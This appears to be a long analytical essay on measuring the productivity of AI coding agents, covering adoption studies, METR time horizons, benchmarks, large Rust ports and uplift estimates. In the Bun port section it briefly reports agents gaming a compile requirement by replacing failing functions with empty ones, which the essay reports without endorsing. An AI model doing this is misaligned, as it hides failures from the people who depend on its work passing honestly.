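Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, found a contrast of this size. They studied open-source projects on GitHub and dated each project's adoption of agents from the first pull request made by one. One group of 401 projects showed no sign of having used an AI editor such as Cursor. Another 117 had configuration files for an AI editor from before the agent arrived. They compared each group with projects that had a similar history but no agents.

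| Change after the first agent pull request | No AI editor before | AI editor already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +18% | +19% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

The 3 percent estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval calculated from the paper's standard error is about −14 to +23 percent, so agents could have helped these projects moderately or held them back. The gap between the two groups is still larger than chance would easily produce. In the projects with AI editors, commits rose by 16 to 28 percent in the first few months and then fell. By the sixth month, they were about 35 percent below the level expected without agents.

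Complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow, based on features such as conditions nested inside other conditions. It rose significantly in both groups. If that reflects the agents' work, changing the code later will take more effort, which a count of commits in the first six months will not include. In the projects with AI editors, however, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request. Such differences before adoption, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge are a concern, weaken the claim that agents caused the rise.

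The gap in commits may also have a cause other than earlier AI use. The projects with AI editors were much more popular, with a median of 423 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) against 68, and handled many more pull requests. Large projects tend to review changes more strictly, which could limit an agent's contributions whatever editor people use. The grouping is also uncertain. Developers can use an AI editor or a chatbot without leaving a configuration file, so some projects in the "no AI editor" group surely had developers who had used AI before.

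The three studies also use different baselines and count different people's work, which helps explain why their figures for the same measure differ so much.

| Study | Whose commits | Compared with | Change with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Individual adopters | Similar developers a year earlier | +109% interactive, +34% autonomous |
| Chen and Stratton, August version | The whole firm | Firms adopting later or never | +20% |
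| Agarwal and colleagues | The whole project | Similar projects without agents | +36% or +3% |

A firm's average includes programmers who don't use the new tool. If a third of a firm's programmers take up agents and each makes 60 percent more commits, the firm's total rises by only 20 percent. Chen and Stratton say this is probably why their estimates are lower than others. Demirer and colleagues compare activity with a year earlier, which raises their figures because anything that made developers in general more active between 2024 and 2025 counts as an effect of the tool. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing projects in the same months, but if some of the comparison projects used AI undetected, the measured effect is too small.

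### Why counts of code favour delegation

An agent given one brief can write a feature, its tests and its documentation, then open a pull request. The user can send several briefs in the time she would need to do one task step by step. Each adds to the count of lines and pull requests, even if the code is longer than necessary or nobody wanted the feature.

A programmer who delegates a task often leaves the checking to someone else. If she submits the result after a quick look, the reviewer is the first person to read it closely. In the cost model's worked example, delegation took 49 minutes of her attention, including 20 for the check. If she leaves the check to a colleague, she spends 29 minutes per task, and her output per hour appears to rise by 69 percent. The team saves no time if the colleague also takes 20 minutes, and it loses time if the colleague, who never saw the brief, needs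 longer.

Agents' pull requests also often need more work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding (2025)* examined 567 pull requests written with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8 percent of them, but 45.1 percent of the accepted ones needed further changes. Maintainers therefore accepted about 46 percent of the 567 as submitted, but a simple count of pull requests gives the rejected and revised ones the same weight.

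Counts of commits can instead understate an agent's work, since an agent might deliver the whole export button in a single commit. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autonomous agents increased commits by 34 percent but pull requests by 72 percent. The researchers take this to mean that such agents are especially effective at producing pull requests. Part of the difference probably arises because these agents submit each task as a pull request, while a developer working alone can add her changes directly to the project. The figures that AI companies such as Anthropic publish on their engineers' code output have the same problem.

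Completed issues and releases are better measures because someone has to judge the work ready, but they miss some improvements. A team can close the same number of issues and solve each one better. Agents can also do work for which nobody opens an issue, such as a one-off script that saves an analyst an afternoon. A smaller increase in releases than in code therefore doesn't prove that the extra code was worthless.

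None of these studies recorded how closely developers supervised their agents. Chen and Stratton's AI records show only which product a firm used, so the rise in completed issues after firms adopt agents averages over an unknown mix of stepwise and delegated use. Demirer and colleagues come closest to isolating delegation, but public code alone let them identify only 24 percent of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025. Those developers did most of their agent work in public. The rest may have been using the agent on company code, where a colleague has to approve the result.

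## Tests of AI agents working alone

Work records rarely show how closely anyone supervised an agent. Benchmarks avoid this problem because most of them involve no supervision. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. For each task, the agent gets a written description and a computer with the necessary files and tools, and it works until it submits a result or reaches a limit on time or cost. Nobody answers its questions or corrects it midway. A program or a person then scores the result, often as pass or fail.

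Suppose a researcher turned the shop's export button into a benchmark task. The description would have to specify how to handle cancelled orders, because a task with two reasonable answers is hard to score. A hidden test would export some sample orders and compare the file with a correct one, and the agent would pass or fail on that result alone.

Such a test estimates *q* from the earlier cost model, the chance that a delegated result is acceptable, for one carefully written brief and one definition of "acceptable". The researcher has already written the brief, a hidden test checks the result, and nobody repairs failures, so the benchmark score leaves out the parts of delegation that take up the user's attention.

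### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of unattended work is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that an AI completes on its own half the time. METR proposed it in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the agent's results. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the agent's horizon is *h* hours, the curve gives the chance of success as

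1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

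METR needed new tasks because *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January version of its test, had relatively few that the latest models could not do. This made its estimates for the strongest models very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that METR had more often guessed than measured how long the longest tasks take humans.

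The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

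Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

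### Why a 27-hour horizon does not save 27 hours

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The latest point on the chart, 27 hours, describes the difficulty of tasks that the agent fails half the time, not the amount of work that people no longer have to do.

Suppose a programmer delegates a task that would take her 27 hours. She spends an hour writing the brief and 7.3 hours checking the result, based on the ratio of review time to working time in GDPval (27 percent). Half the time the result is bad, and she does the whole task by hand. On average she spends 1 + 7.3 + 0.5 × 27, or 21.8 hours, which saves her 5.2 hours.

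A benchmark has a test that finds failures immediately. If the programmer had such a test, she would save 12.5 hours. She would also save more time if she could repair a bad result instead of starting again.

METR's human times, including the 27 hours, come from skilled people who are new to the project. In METR's original paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve a few issues in METR's own code. Someone who already knows the project and works five times as fast would finish the 27-hour task in 5.4 hours.

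| User | By hand | Attention time when delegating | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the project | 27 h | 21.8 h | 5.2 h |
| New to the project, with an automatic test | 27 h | 14.5 h | 12.5 h |
| Maintainer, five times as fast | 5.4 h | 5.2 h | 0.2 h |

The maintainer in the last row saves only about a quarter of an hour by delegating, even though her checking speed is assumed to rise in proportion to her working speed. If she worked 18 times as fast as the contractors, she would lose time by delegating, because she could do the task herself in an hour and a half and the brief alone takes an hour.

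Most users would do better to delegate shorter tasks. If tasks completed with 50 percent reliability are still roughly five times as long as those completed with 80 percent reliability, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent completes tasks of about 5.4 hours at 80 percent. The 80 percent figure is more useful for deciding what to delegate, though it still leaves out the user's own time.

### Tests that people score

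Automatic scoring limits a benchmark to tasks whose results a program can check. Other tests use human judges, so they can cover more kinds of work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional about 29 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

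That is remarkable progress in 13 months, on work that is mostly not programming. The test is also stricter than many clients would apply, because the agent gets only one attempt, while a freelancer can ask the client questions and revise a first draft after comments. But a client who relied on the best agent would have to check every delivery to find the 59 percent that fell short, and the score does not include the time she spends checking.

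GDPval uses a similar comparison for shorter tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat a professional in 83 percent of comparisons, up from 39 percent for GPT-5. The expected speedup from one attempt rose less steeply, from 1.12 to about 2.2, according to OpenAI's formula and assuming the expert's review time is unchanged.

Models do less well on tasks that consist of making a judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks of this kind from METR's November update. METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Training them to choose a research direction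 is harder because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks may therefore do little to predict how a model will perform on a 27-hour task that consists mostly of such choices.

### Success rates on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents succeed on tasks that the company's own researchers give them. In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These tasks come from ordinary work, so the quality of the briefs depends on the researchers who wrote them.

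The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent when they wrote code for running and serving models. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers delegated harder work as their trust grew, but overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

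These rates can be compared with a time horizon by using METR's curve. For each month in the table, the curve is drawn through the two success rates, with each rate placed at the midpoint of its band on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | Length completed 50% of the time | Length completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

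This calculation is rough, especially in the 80 percent column, which extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either band. Still, the October horizon at 50 percent is only about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, while the length of tasks completed with 80 percent reliability hardly changed.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar result by a different method, using general benchmark scores to estimate the METR-style horizons of the models that OpenAI and Google use internally. At 80 percent success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as that in Google's. Another of Naam's comparisons implies that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent is about 12 minutes. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy real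 work, and that forecasters should rely on company data instead.

The company data have their own bias, because a task counts as unsuccessful for the agent if a researcher stepped in. The agent might have finished anyway, and the researcher may have intervened only to save time or change the goal. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. METR's result is probably the better measure of what a model can do with a clear brief and no interruptions, while OpenAI's is closer to what its researchers get when they delegate.

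### When the user can supply the missing step

A model with a low solo score can still be useful to someone who works with it step by step. Suppose every task in a benchmark has ten steps, and an agent does nine perfectly but always fails at the same one, perhaps because that step requires a fact only the user knows. The agent scores zero when working alone, but a user who takes ten seconds to supply the fact gets a finished task, with nearly all the work done by the model.

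In the experiment with the 20 students, people working with OpenHands completed tasks that the agent had failed alone. OpenAI's records suggest that this is common. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35 percent of tasks that agents completed alone were less than half of all successes, so the total success rate, with or without human help, was more than 70 percent. The true figure may be lower, since OpenAI changed its method between the two reports and agents may have needed less help by October.

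OpenAI does not say how much work an intervention took. It could have been a one-line answer or an hour of debugging, and the model is much less useful in the second case. An agent working alone could get a low score in either case. To predict how much people would gain from using the model step by step, researchers need to know where the agent went wrong and how long a person took to fix the problem, and pass-or-fail results don't include this information.

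### When a passing result is not good enough

A high solo score can overstate how useful an agent's work is, because a result can pass the test and still be unsuitable for its intended use. SWE-bench, a standard test of programming agents, takes reported problems from open-source projects and scores the agent's fix by running the project's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers of some of these projects review fixes that agents had written between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Reasons included poor code quality and violations of the projects' conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

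If this ratio applied to an agent that passes 80 percent of the tests, a maintainer could accept about 40 percent of its fixes as submitted, so *q* in the cost model's worked example would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. With the same 70-minute repair, delegation would take 77 minutes of attention, more than working step by step. But a fix that breaks a naming convention takes much less time to repair than one that doesn't work, so *R* should be smaller too.

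METR had found a larger gap in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models from its early-2025 trial, 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' tests about 38 percent of the time, but none of the passing results that METR reviewed was ready to merge. They had inadequate tests or documentation, or other faults in the code. This helps explain how developers could be slower with a model that scored well on benchmarks.

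Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may follow conventions better. METR also points out that the agents in the SWE-bench study had no chance to revise their work after a maintainer's comments, as a human programmer would. Many of the rejected fixes might have needed only one more round of revision, so the study can't show that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. But somebody would have had to read the result and ask for the revision, and benchmarks don't measure that effort.

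### AI alone and people with AI

Comparing AI working alone with people using the same AI can show more directly what solo scores miss. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

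Combining people with AI tended to produce better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was stronger. Combinations also did worse on decision tasks, such as classifying an image, and showed gains on tasks that involved creating something.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and in most of them a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made a single choice. This is unlike programming with AI, whether the programmer works through ten requests or delegates a day's work. The finding is still a warning that people can reject an AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

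Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios and asked them to decide what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than a control group that used its usual sources. Users often left out details that the model needed or did not adopt its correct suggestions.

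When tested alone, the models received the complete scenario, written by doctors, just as an agent in a benchmark receives a complete task. The participants had to decide what to tell the model. An accurate model was therefore of little help to people who did not know what to mention or which of its answers to believe. The participants were laypeople using models from 2024, and a doctor with a current model might get very different results.

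#### Benchmarks that include a user

Some recent benchmarks include a user to measure how well a model works with someone. In *Collaborative Gym* (2025), Shao and colleagues let people and agents work together on travel plans, data tables and surveys of related research. Either could act or send a message at any time. Real users preferred the best collaborative agent's work to a fully autonomous agent's in 86 percent of comparisons for travel planning, 74 percent for data analysis and 66 percent for related research. The gain was largest for travel planning, where the result depended most on what the user wanted.

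Recruiting real users is slow and expensive, so many researchers have a second language model play the user. *τ²-Bench* (Barres et al., 2025) had an agent help a simulated customer with a faulty phone. In one version the agent could carry out every step itself, and in the other it had to guide the customer through some of them. Agents did much worse in the second version, although the solution was the same.

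Working in several turns can also make the model less reliable. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal them one piece at a time. Average performance fell by 39 percent across six kinds of task. The models often guessed at the missing information early and then stuck to their first attempt. This is evidence that stepwise use does not always get better results from a model. But the simulated user never checked an answer or told the model to start afresh, which is most of what a person does when working in steps.

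Simulated users are doubtful substitutes for real ones. When Bean and colleagues repeated their study with simulated patients, the results did not predict how the human participants failed. None of these benchmarks measures how much time the user spends attending to the agent, so an agent that asks forty questions and produces a slightly better travel plan would score higher than one that asks two, even though many travellers would prefer the second.

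### What changes as agents become more reliable

Solo tests should become a better guide to delegated work as the success rate, *q*, rises. In the cost model's worked example, raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.98 cuts the average repair time from 14 minutes to 1.4. Delegation then takes about 36 minutes of the user's attention, nearly all of it for briefing and checking. The user's skill at repairing bad results, which a solo test can't measure, hardly affects that total.

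A solo test on many similar tasks could also justify less checking, because it could give a user some of the confidence she would otherwise get only by checking hundreds of results herself.

Benchmarks may lag behind what agents can do. Cotra argued in March 2026 that recent results were better than a naive reading of the agents' measured horizon would suggest. She guessed that by the end of the year the horizon on software tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Kinniment and colleagues' figure of 27 hours comes from a new set of tasks, so it neither confirms nor refutes that guess.

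The strength of this reply depends on whether the user's tasks resemble those in the test. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that agents perform best on software tasks that need little novel thinking and can be verified easily and with few resources. Its author had GPT-5.4 grade METR's tasks to find out which properties made them difficult for AI, and concluded that simple, measurable properties did not describe the pattern well. A programmer therefore can't easily tell from a published time horizon which of her own tasks an agent will complete. She can find out by delegating some of them and recording how long she spends writing the brief, checking the work and fixing it.

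## Self-reports, showcase projects and estimates of time saved

Benchmarks leave out the work of briefing an agent and checking its output. Personal accounts, work logs and surveys include that work, and some cover projects far larger than any researcher could assign in an experiment. But someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, which is especially hard for the most impressive projects because nobody would have attempted them without it.

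### Two large translations

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a programming language in which they had to release memory by hand, and their mistakes in doing so caused crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

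Sumner, who created Bun, prepared and tested the process before starting on all 1,448 files. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. Other copies of Claude documented when the program should release each piece of memory. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files. In the full run, one copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies were running at once.

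For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched this process, read output and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began interfering with each other's files through Git, the program that tracks changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced functions that wouldn't with empty ones. He had the reviewing agents reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. The agents made most of the intermediate decisions, as in delegated use, but Sumner stayed on the task, as in stepwise use. He doesn't report how many hours of his attention it took.

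Sumner could supervise the process without reading every line because Bun already had an exceptionally thorough set of tests. They make about 1.4 million checks on Linux and work whatever language Bun is written in. He merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. The port still introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed. One arose because a debugging check in the old code also carried out a step that a feature needed. Rust removes such checks from released programs, so the feature worked for the developers but broke for some users.

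The comparison with manual work rests on Sumner's judgment that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He has relevant experience, since he wrote the first version of Bun in a year, starting by porting another program by hand. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the AI port. The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

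Doing three engineer-years of work in 11 days is a speedup of about 100 per person, or about 33 in elapsed time (a year against 11 days). But the 11 days end when Sumner merged the code. Anthropic first released a version of Claude Code that ran on the port on 17 June, 45 days after the start. Counting to that date reduces the elapsed-time speedup to about eight. Sumner doesn't say whether his hypothetical year includes a similar period of checking and repair.

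GitHub's port of its Copilot runtime to Rust took longer. The runtime is the software that runs an agent's sessions, tools and calls to models. Jovanović (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that the port took about 14.5 weeks and cost roughly $120,000 in AI use, and that agents wrote most of its more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub led the work, while teammates reviewed it and built the parts that let other programs use the runtime. GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", which Jovanović calls true in a narrow sense.

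The team kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The team replaced the old code piece by piece in 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, and Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

*Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that the project would once have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two". This is too vague to support a speedup figure, because it could mean five person-years (five developers for one year) or 20 (ten developers for two years).

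Both projects were translations, which suit delegation unusually well. The old program already specifies almost everything the new one should do, so the user can write a short brief for an enormous task and check the result with tests. The projects show that one engineer, with help from colleagues, can direct agents through a very large, well-specified job. They provide little evidence of how well agents would build a new feature whose requirements nobody has written down. METR similarly warns that the tasks in MirrorCode, a test in which agents reproduce existing software, may not represent software engineering in general.

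Companies are also more likely to publicize successful projects. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists other large rewrites, including those at Shopify, X and Discord. A company that abandoned a port after two weeks would have much less reason to write about it.

### A record that includes the failures

Microsoft's account of using Copilot's autonomous agent on .NET, its platform for building software, gives a better idea of routine delegation because it includes unsuccessful attempts. The engineers began in May 2025 with .NET's core repository, which Microsoft describes as one of the most complex and closely scrutinised open-source codebases in the world. Over the next ten months, the agent opened 878 pull requests there, and Microsoft merged 535 of them, or 61 percent. The other 343 include any still under review.

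The merged changes added over 95,000 lines, an average of about 180 each. The agents on the Copilot port therefore produced more than eight times as many lines in about a third of the time. Newer models may explain part of this difference, but the kind of work also explains part of it. An engineer who delegates small changes to .NET has to explain what she wants and decide whether the result is good enough for each one. If reviewing a rejected pull request takes 20 minutes, reviewing 343 of them would take more than 110 hours, and an account of one successful project would leave out that time.

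### Three measures of uplift

Sumner says that without AI his team would never have spent a year on the port and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. He is therefore comparing against a project that would not have happened, which is common when AI speeds up some kinds of work much more than others.

In May 2026, METR distinguished three measures of uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's productivity. *Uplift on old tasks* is how much faster AI makes someone at the work she would have chosen without it. *Uplift on new tasks* is how much longer the work she now chooses would take without AI. *Uplift in value* is how much more she achieves overall, once she has changed how she spends her time.

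METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends half of her eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. AI doubles her speed on pull requests but doesn't help with documents.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4, at 1 hour each | 4, at 1 hour each |
| Pull requests | 4, at 1 hour each | 8, at half an hour each |

Her old day's work, four of each, took eight hours without AI and now takes six, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 33 percent. Her new day's work takes eight hours with the same tool and would have taken 12 without it, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 50 percent.

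The gain in value lies between 33 and 50 percent. The 33 percent is too low because it leaves out the extra pull requests she can write in the two spare hours. The 50 percent is too high because it includes each extra pull request at the full hour it would once have taken, and when pull requests took that long, she chose to write only four. If the value of her day is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41 percent.

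The gap widens as the speedup grows. In METR's second example, a document takes an hour and AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one. Uplift is then 67 percent on old tasks, 124 percent in value and 200 percent on new tasks. Someone who reported only the last figure would claim that the engineer's output had tripled, when the engineer produces about 2.2 times as much value.

Economists have long known the same result from price indices, where the measured change in the cost of living depends on whether one prices last year's shopping or this year's. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the ordering for someone who divides her time optimally, assuming that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. Real users may not divide their time optimally, because they choose tasks by how much they think AI helps, which they can misjudge badly, as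 developers did in METR's first trial. METR acknowledges that such mistakes could even reverse the order of the three measures.

### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it quick, when the gain in value is much smaller than the time saved. *Formal Uplift* gives an example from one of its two authors, who started building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Each would previously have taken months. Cursor and an earlier Claude model had also made such apps easier to build, but not by enough for him to bother. Cunningham and Whitfill conclude that the gain in value was modest, because he had built almost no apps when they took longer to build.

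This example also shows why delegation widens the gap more than stepwise use does. A user who works step by step must attend to every part of a project, so a project ten times as large takes her roughly ten times as long. In the cost model's worked example, stepwise use halved the time tasks took, so she would start a 40-hour project only if she thought it worth at least 20 hours of her time. If she can delegate the project with half an hour of briefing and half an hour of checking, she only has to think it worth more than one hour. The estimated time saved is then 39 hours, even though the project may be worth only two hours of her time.

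A few such projects can dominate an average. METR imagines an academic who spends a tenth of her week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't help with the rest of her work, her uplift on new tasks is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9. If the website is worth only twice the time she spent on it, her uplift in value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2, or 1.1.

The same reasoning puts limits on the value of the Bun port, which can't be calculated from the 100-fold speedup. Before AI, Sumner didn't think the port was worth a year of three engineers' time, during which Bun would have had no other improvements. With AI, he thought it was worth 11 days and the cost of the model. Its value is probably between the two. It may well be high, because the new version fixes 128 bugs that remained in the old one, and in a test of 2,000 repeated builds it used about 0.6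 gigabytes of memory instead of 6.7.

Task substitution can also stay hidden within a category of work. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) of Anthropic estimated that the Claude chatbot could raise productivity across the economy by about 17 percent. They found that people regularly used it for about 11 percent of work tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time for these by 80 percent, a fivefold speedup. The standard formula, 0.11 × ln 5, gives the overall figure. The categories of work predate AI, so this figure should understate the gain in value, but METR thinks it is probably still too high. Claude may write a memo five times as fast when the user supplies all the source material, but the category "reports and memos" also includes memos that nobody would give to a chatbot.

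### Time savings in 5,305 transcripts

METR's Amy Deng tried to measure time savings from the records that an agent leaves behind, as a cheaper alternative to trials in which people have to work without AI. The data were 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff in January 2026. For each person and day, the savings factor is

estimated hours without AI / estimated hours with AI.

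For the numerator, one language model summarised each transcript and a second estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful results. Its instructions excluded failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. For the denominator, the analysis divided each day into ten-minute blocks and added up those in which the user had typed at least one message, counting each block once even if the user had written to several agents.

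The denominator is a rough measure of attention time. The method counts ten minutes if someone reads a long result for half an hour and then types one reply, and also if she types one line and goes to lunch. Undercounting reading time is a particular concern for delegated use, where checking can mean reading silently for a long time.

The savings factors, with their uncertainty, ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The table shows the central estimate for each person.

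| Person | Main agents running at once, on average | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Person A came close to full delegation. He wrote detailed plans with instructions for checking the results, and his agents sometimes ran for one to three hours or more while he started others. He often had more than ten sessions open, but on average only 2.32 main agents were active at once.

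Concurrency can't explain the whole difference in savings between people. Person A had 2.2 times as many agents running as person G, but his savings factor was 5.5 times as high. He also used Claude Code for far more hours, probably had more practice, and may have had more suitable tasks. METR says it cannot establish cause and effect, though it believes working with several agents may substantially raise the savings.

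#### Why the result is an upper bound

Multiplying person A's savings factor by his hours gives about 130 hours of unaided work per active day, or more than three ordinary working weeks. METR does not believe that anyone there produced that much extra value and treats each factor as a "soft upper bound" on a person's real uplift.

Estimates of time saved can overstate productivity gains partly because of task substitution, where people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped or done less thoroughly. One staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them, representing about 47 percent of the estimated time without AI, would not have existed without it. If that work was worthless, the person's savings factor across all eight should be a little over half as large. The most extreme transcript, with a savings factor of 196, has the same problem. After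 two messages from the user, an agent evaluated 23 software tools against a specification, which the model estimated would have taken an engineer 13 hours. Without AI, most people would probably try three or four tools and choose one.

The model's estimates of the unaided hours also tended to be too high. When METR compared them with 34 staff estimates, they were typically within a factor of two or three, but mostly longer. The model counted a session as successful if the user left without complaining, and it could not detect when the next session was a second attempt at the same task. When METR asked several staff members how much faster they had been on particular days, every answer was below the calculated speedup.

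The transcripts also omit work done without Claude Code. Someone who works four times as fast with Claude Code for half of an eight-hour day and spends the other four hours in meetings has an overall uplift of 2.5. METR calls the bound "soft" because a person could gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, although it considers this unlikely for these staff.

One error may run in the opposite direction, and it affects trials more than transcripts. METR's trials had developers do tasks one at a time, so they can miss any benefit from running several agents at once. METR suggests letting participants work on several tasks together or giving them larger ones. That would bring a trial closer to how people delegate, but it would also make the time spent on each task harder to define, which was already a problem in METR's second trial.

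### More than a day's work in a day

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to the people who build OpenAI's Codex. It examined pull requests that 41 core contributors merged into the public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up the estimated hours for each contributor on each day.

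| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The last column shows the share of days on which somebody produced more than an unaided engineer could have in 24 hours. It rose from 2 to 8 percent. The 2 percent is based on only two such days in the first quarter, but the increase since late 2025 is based on much more data.

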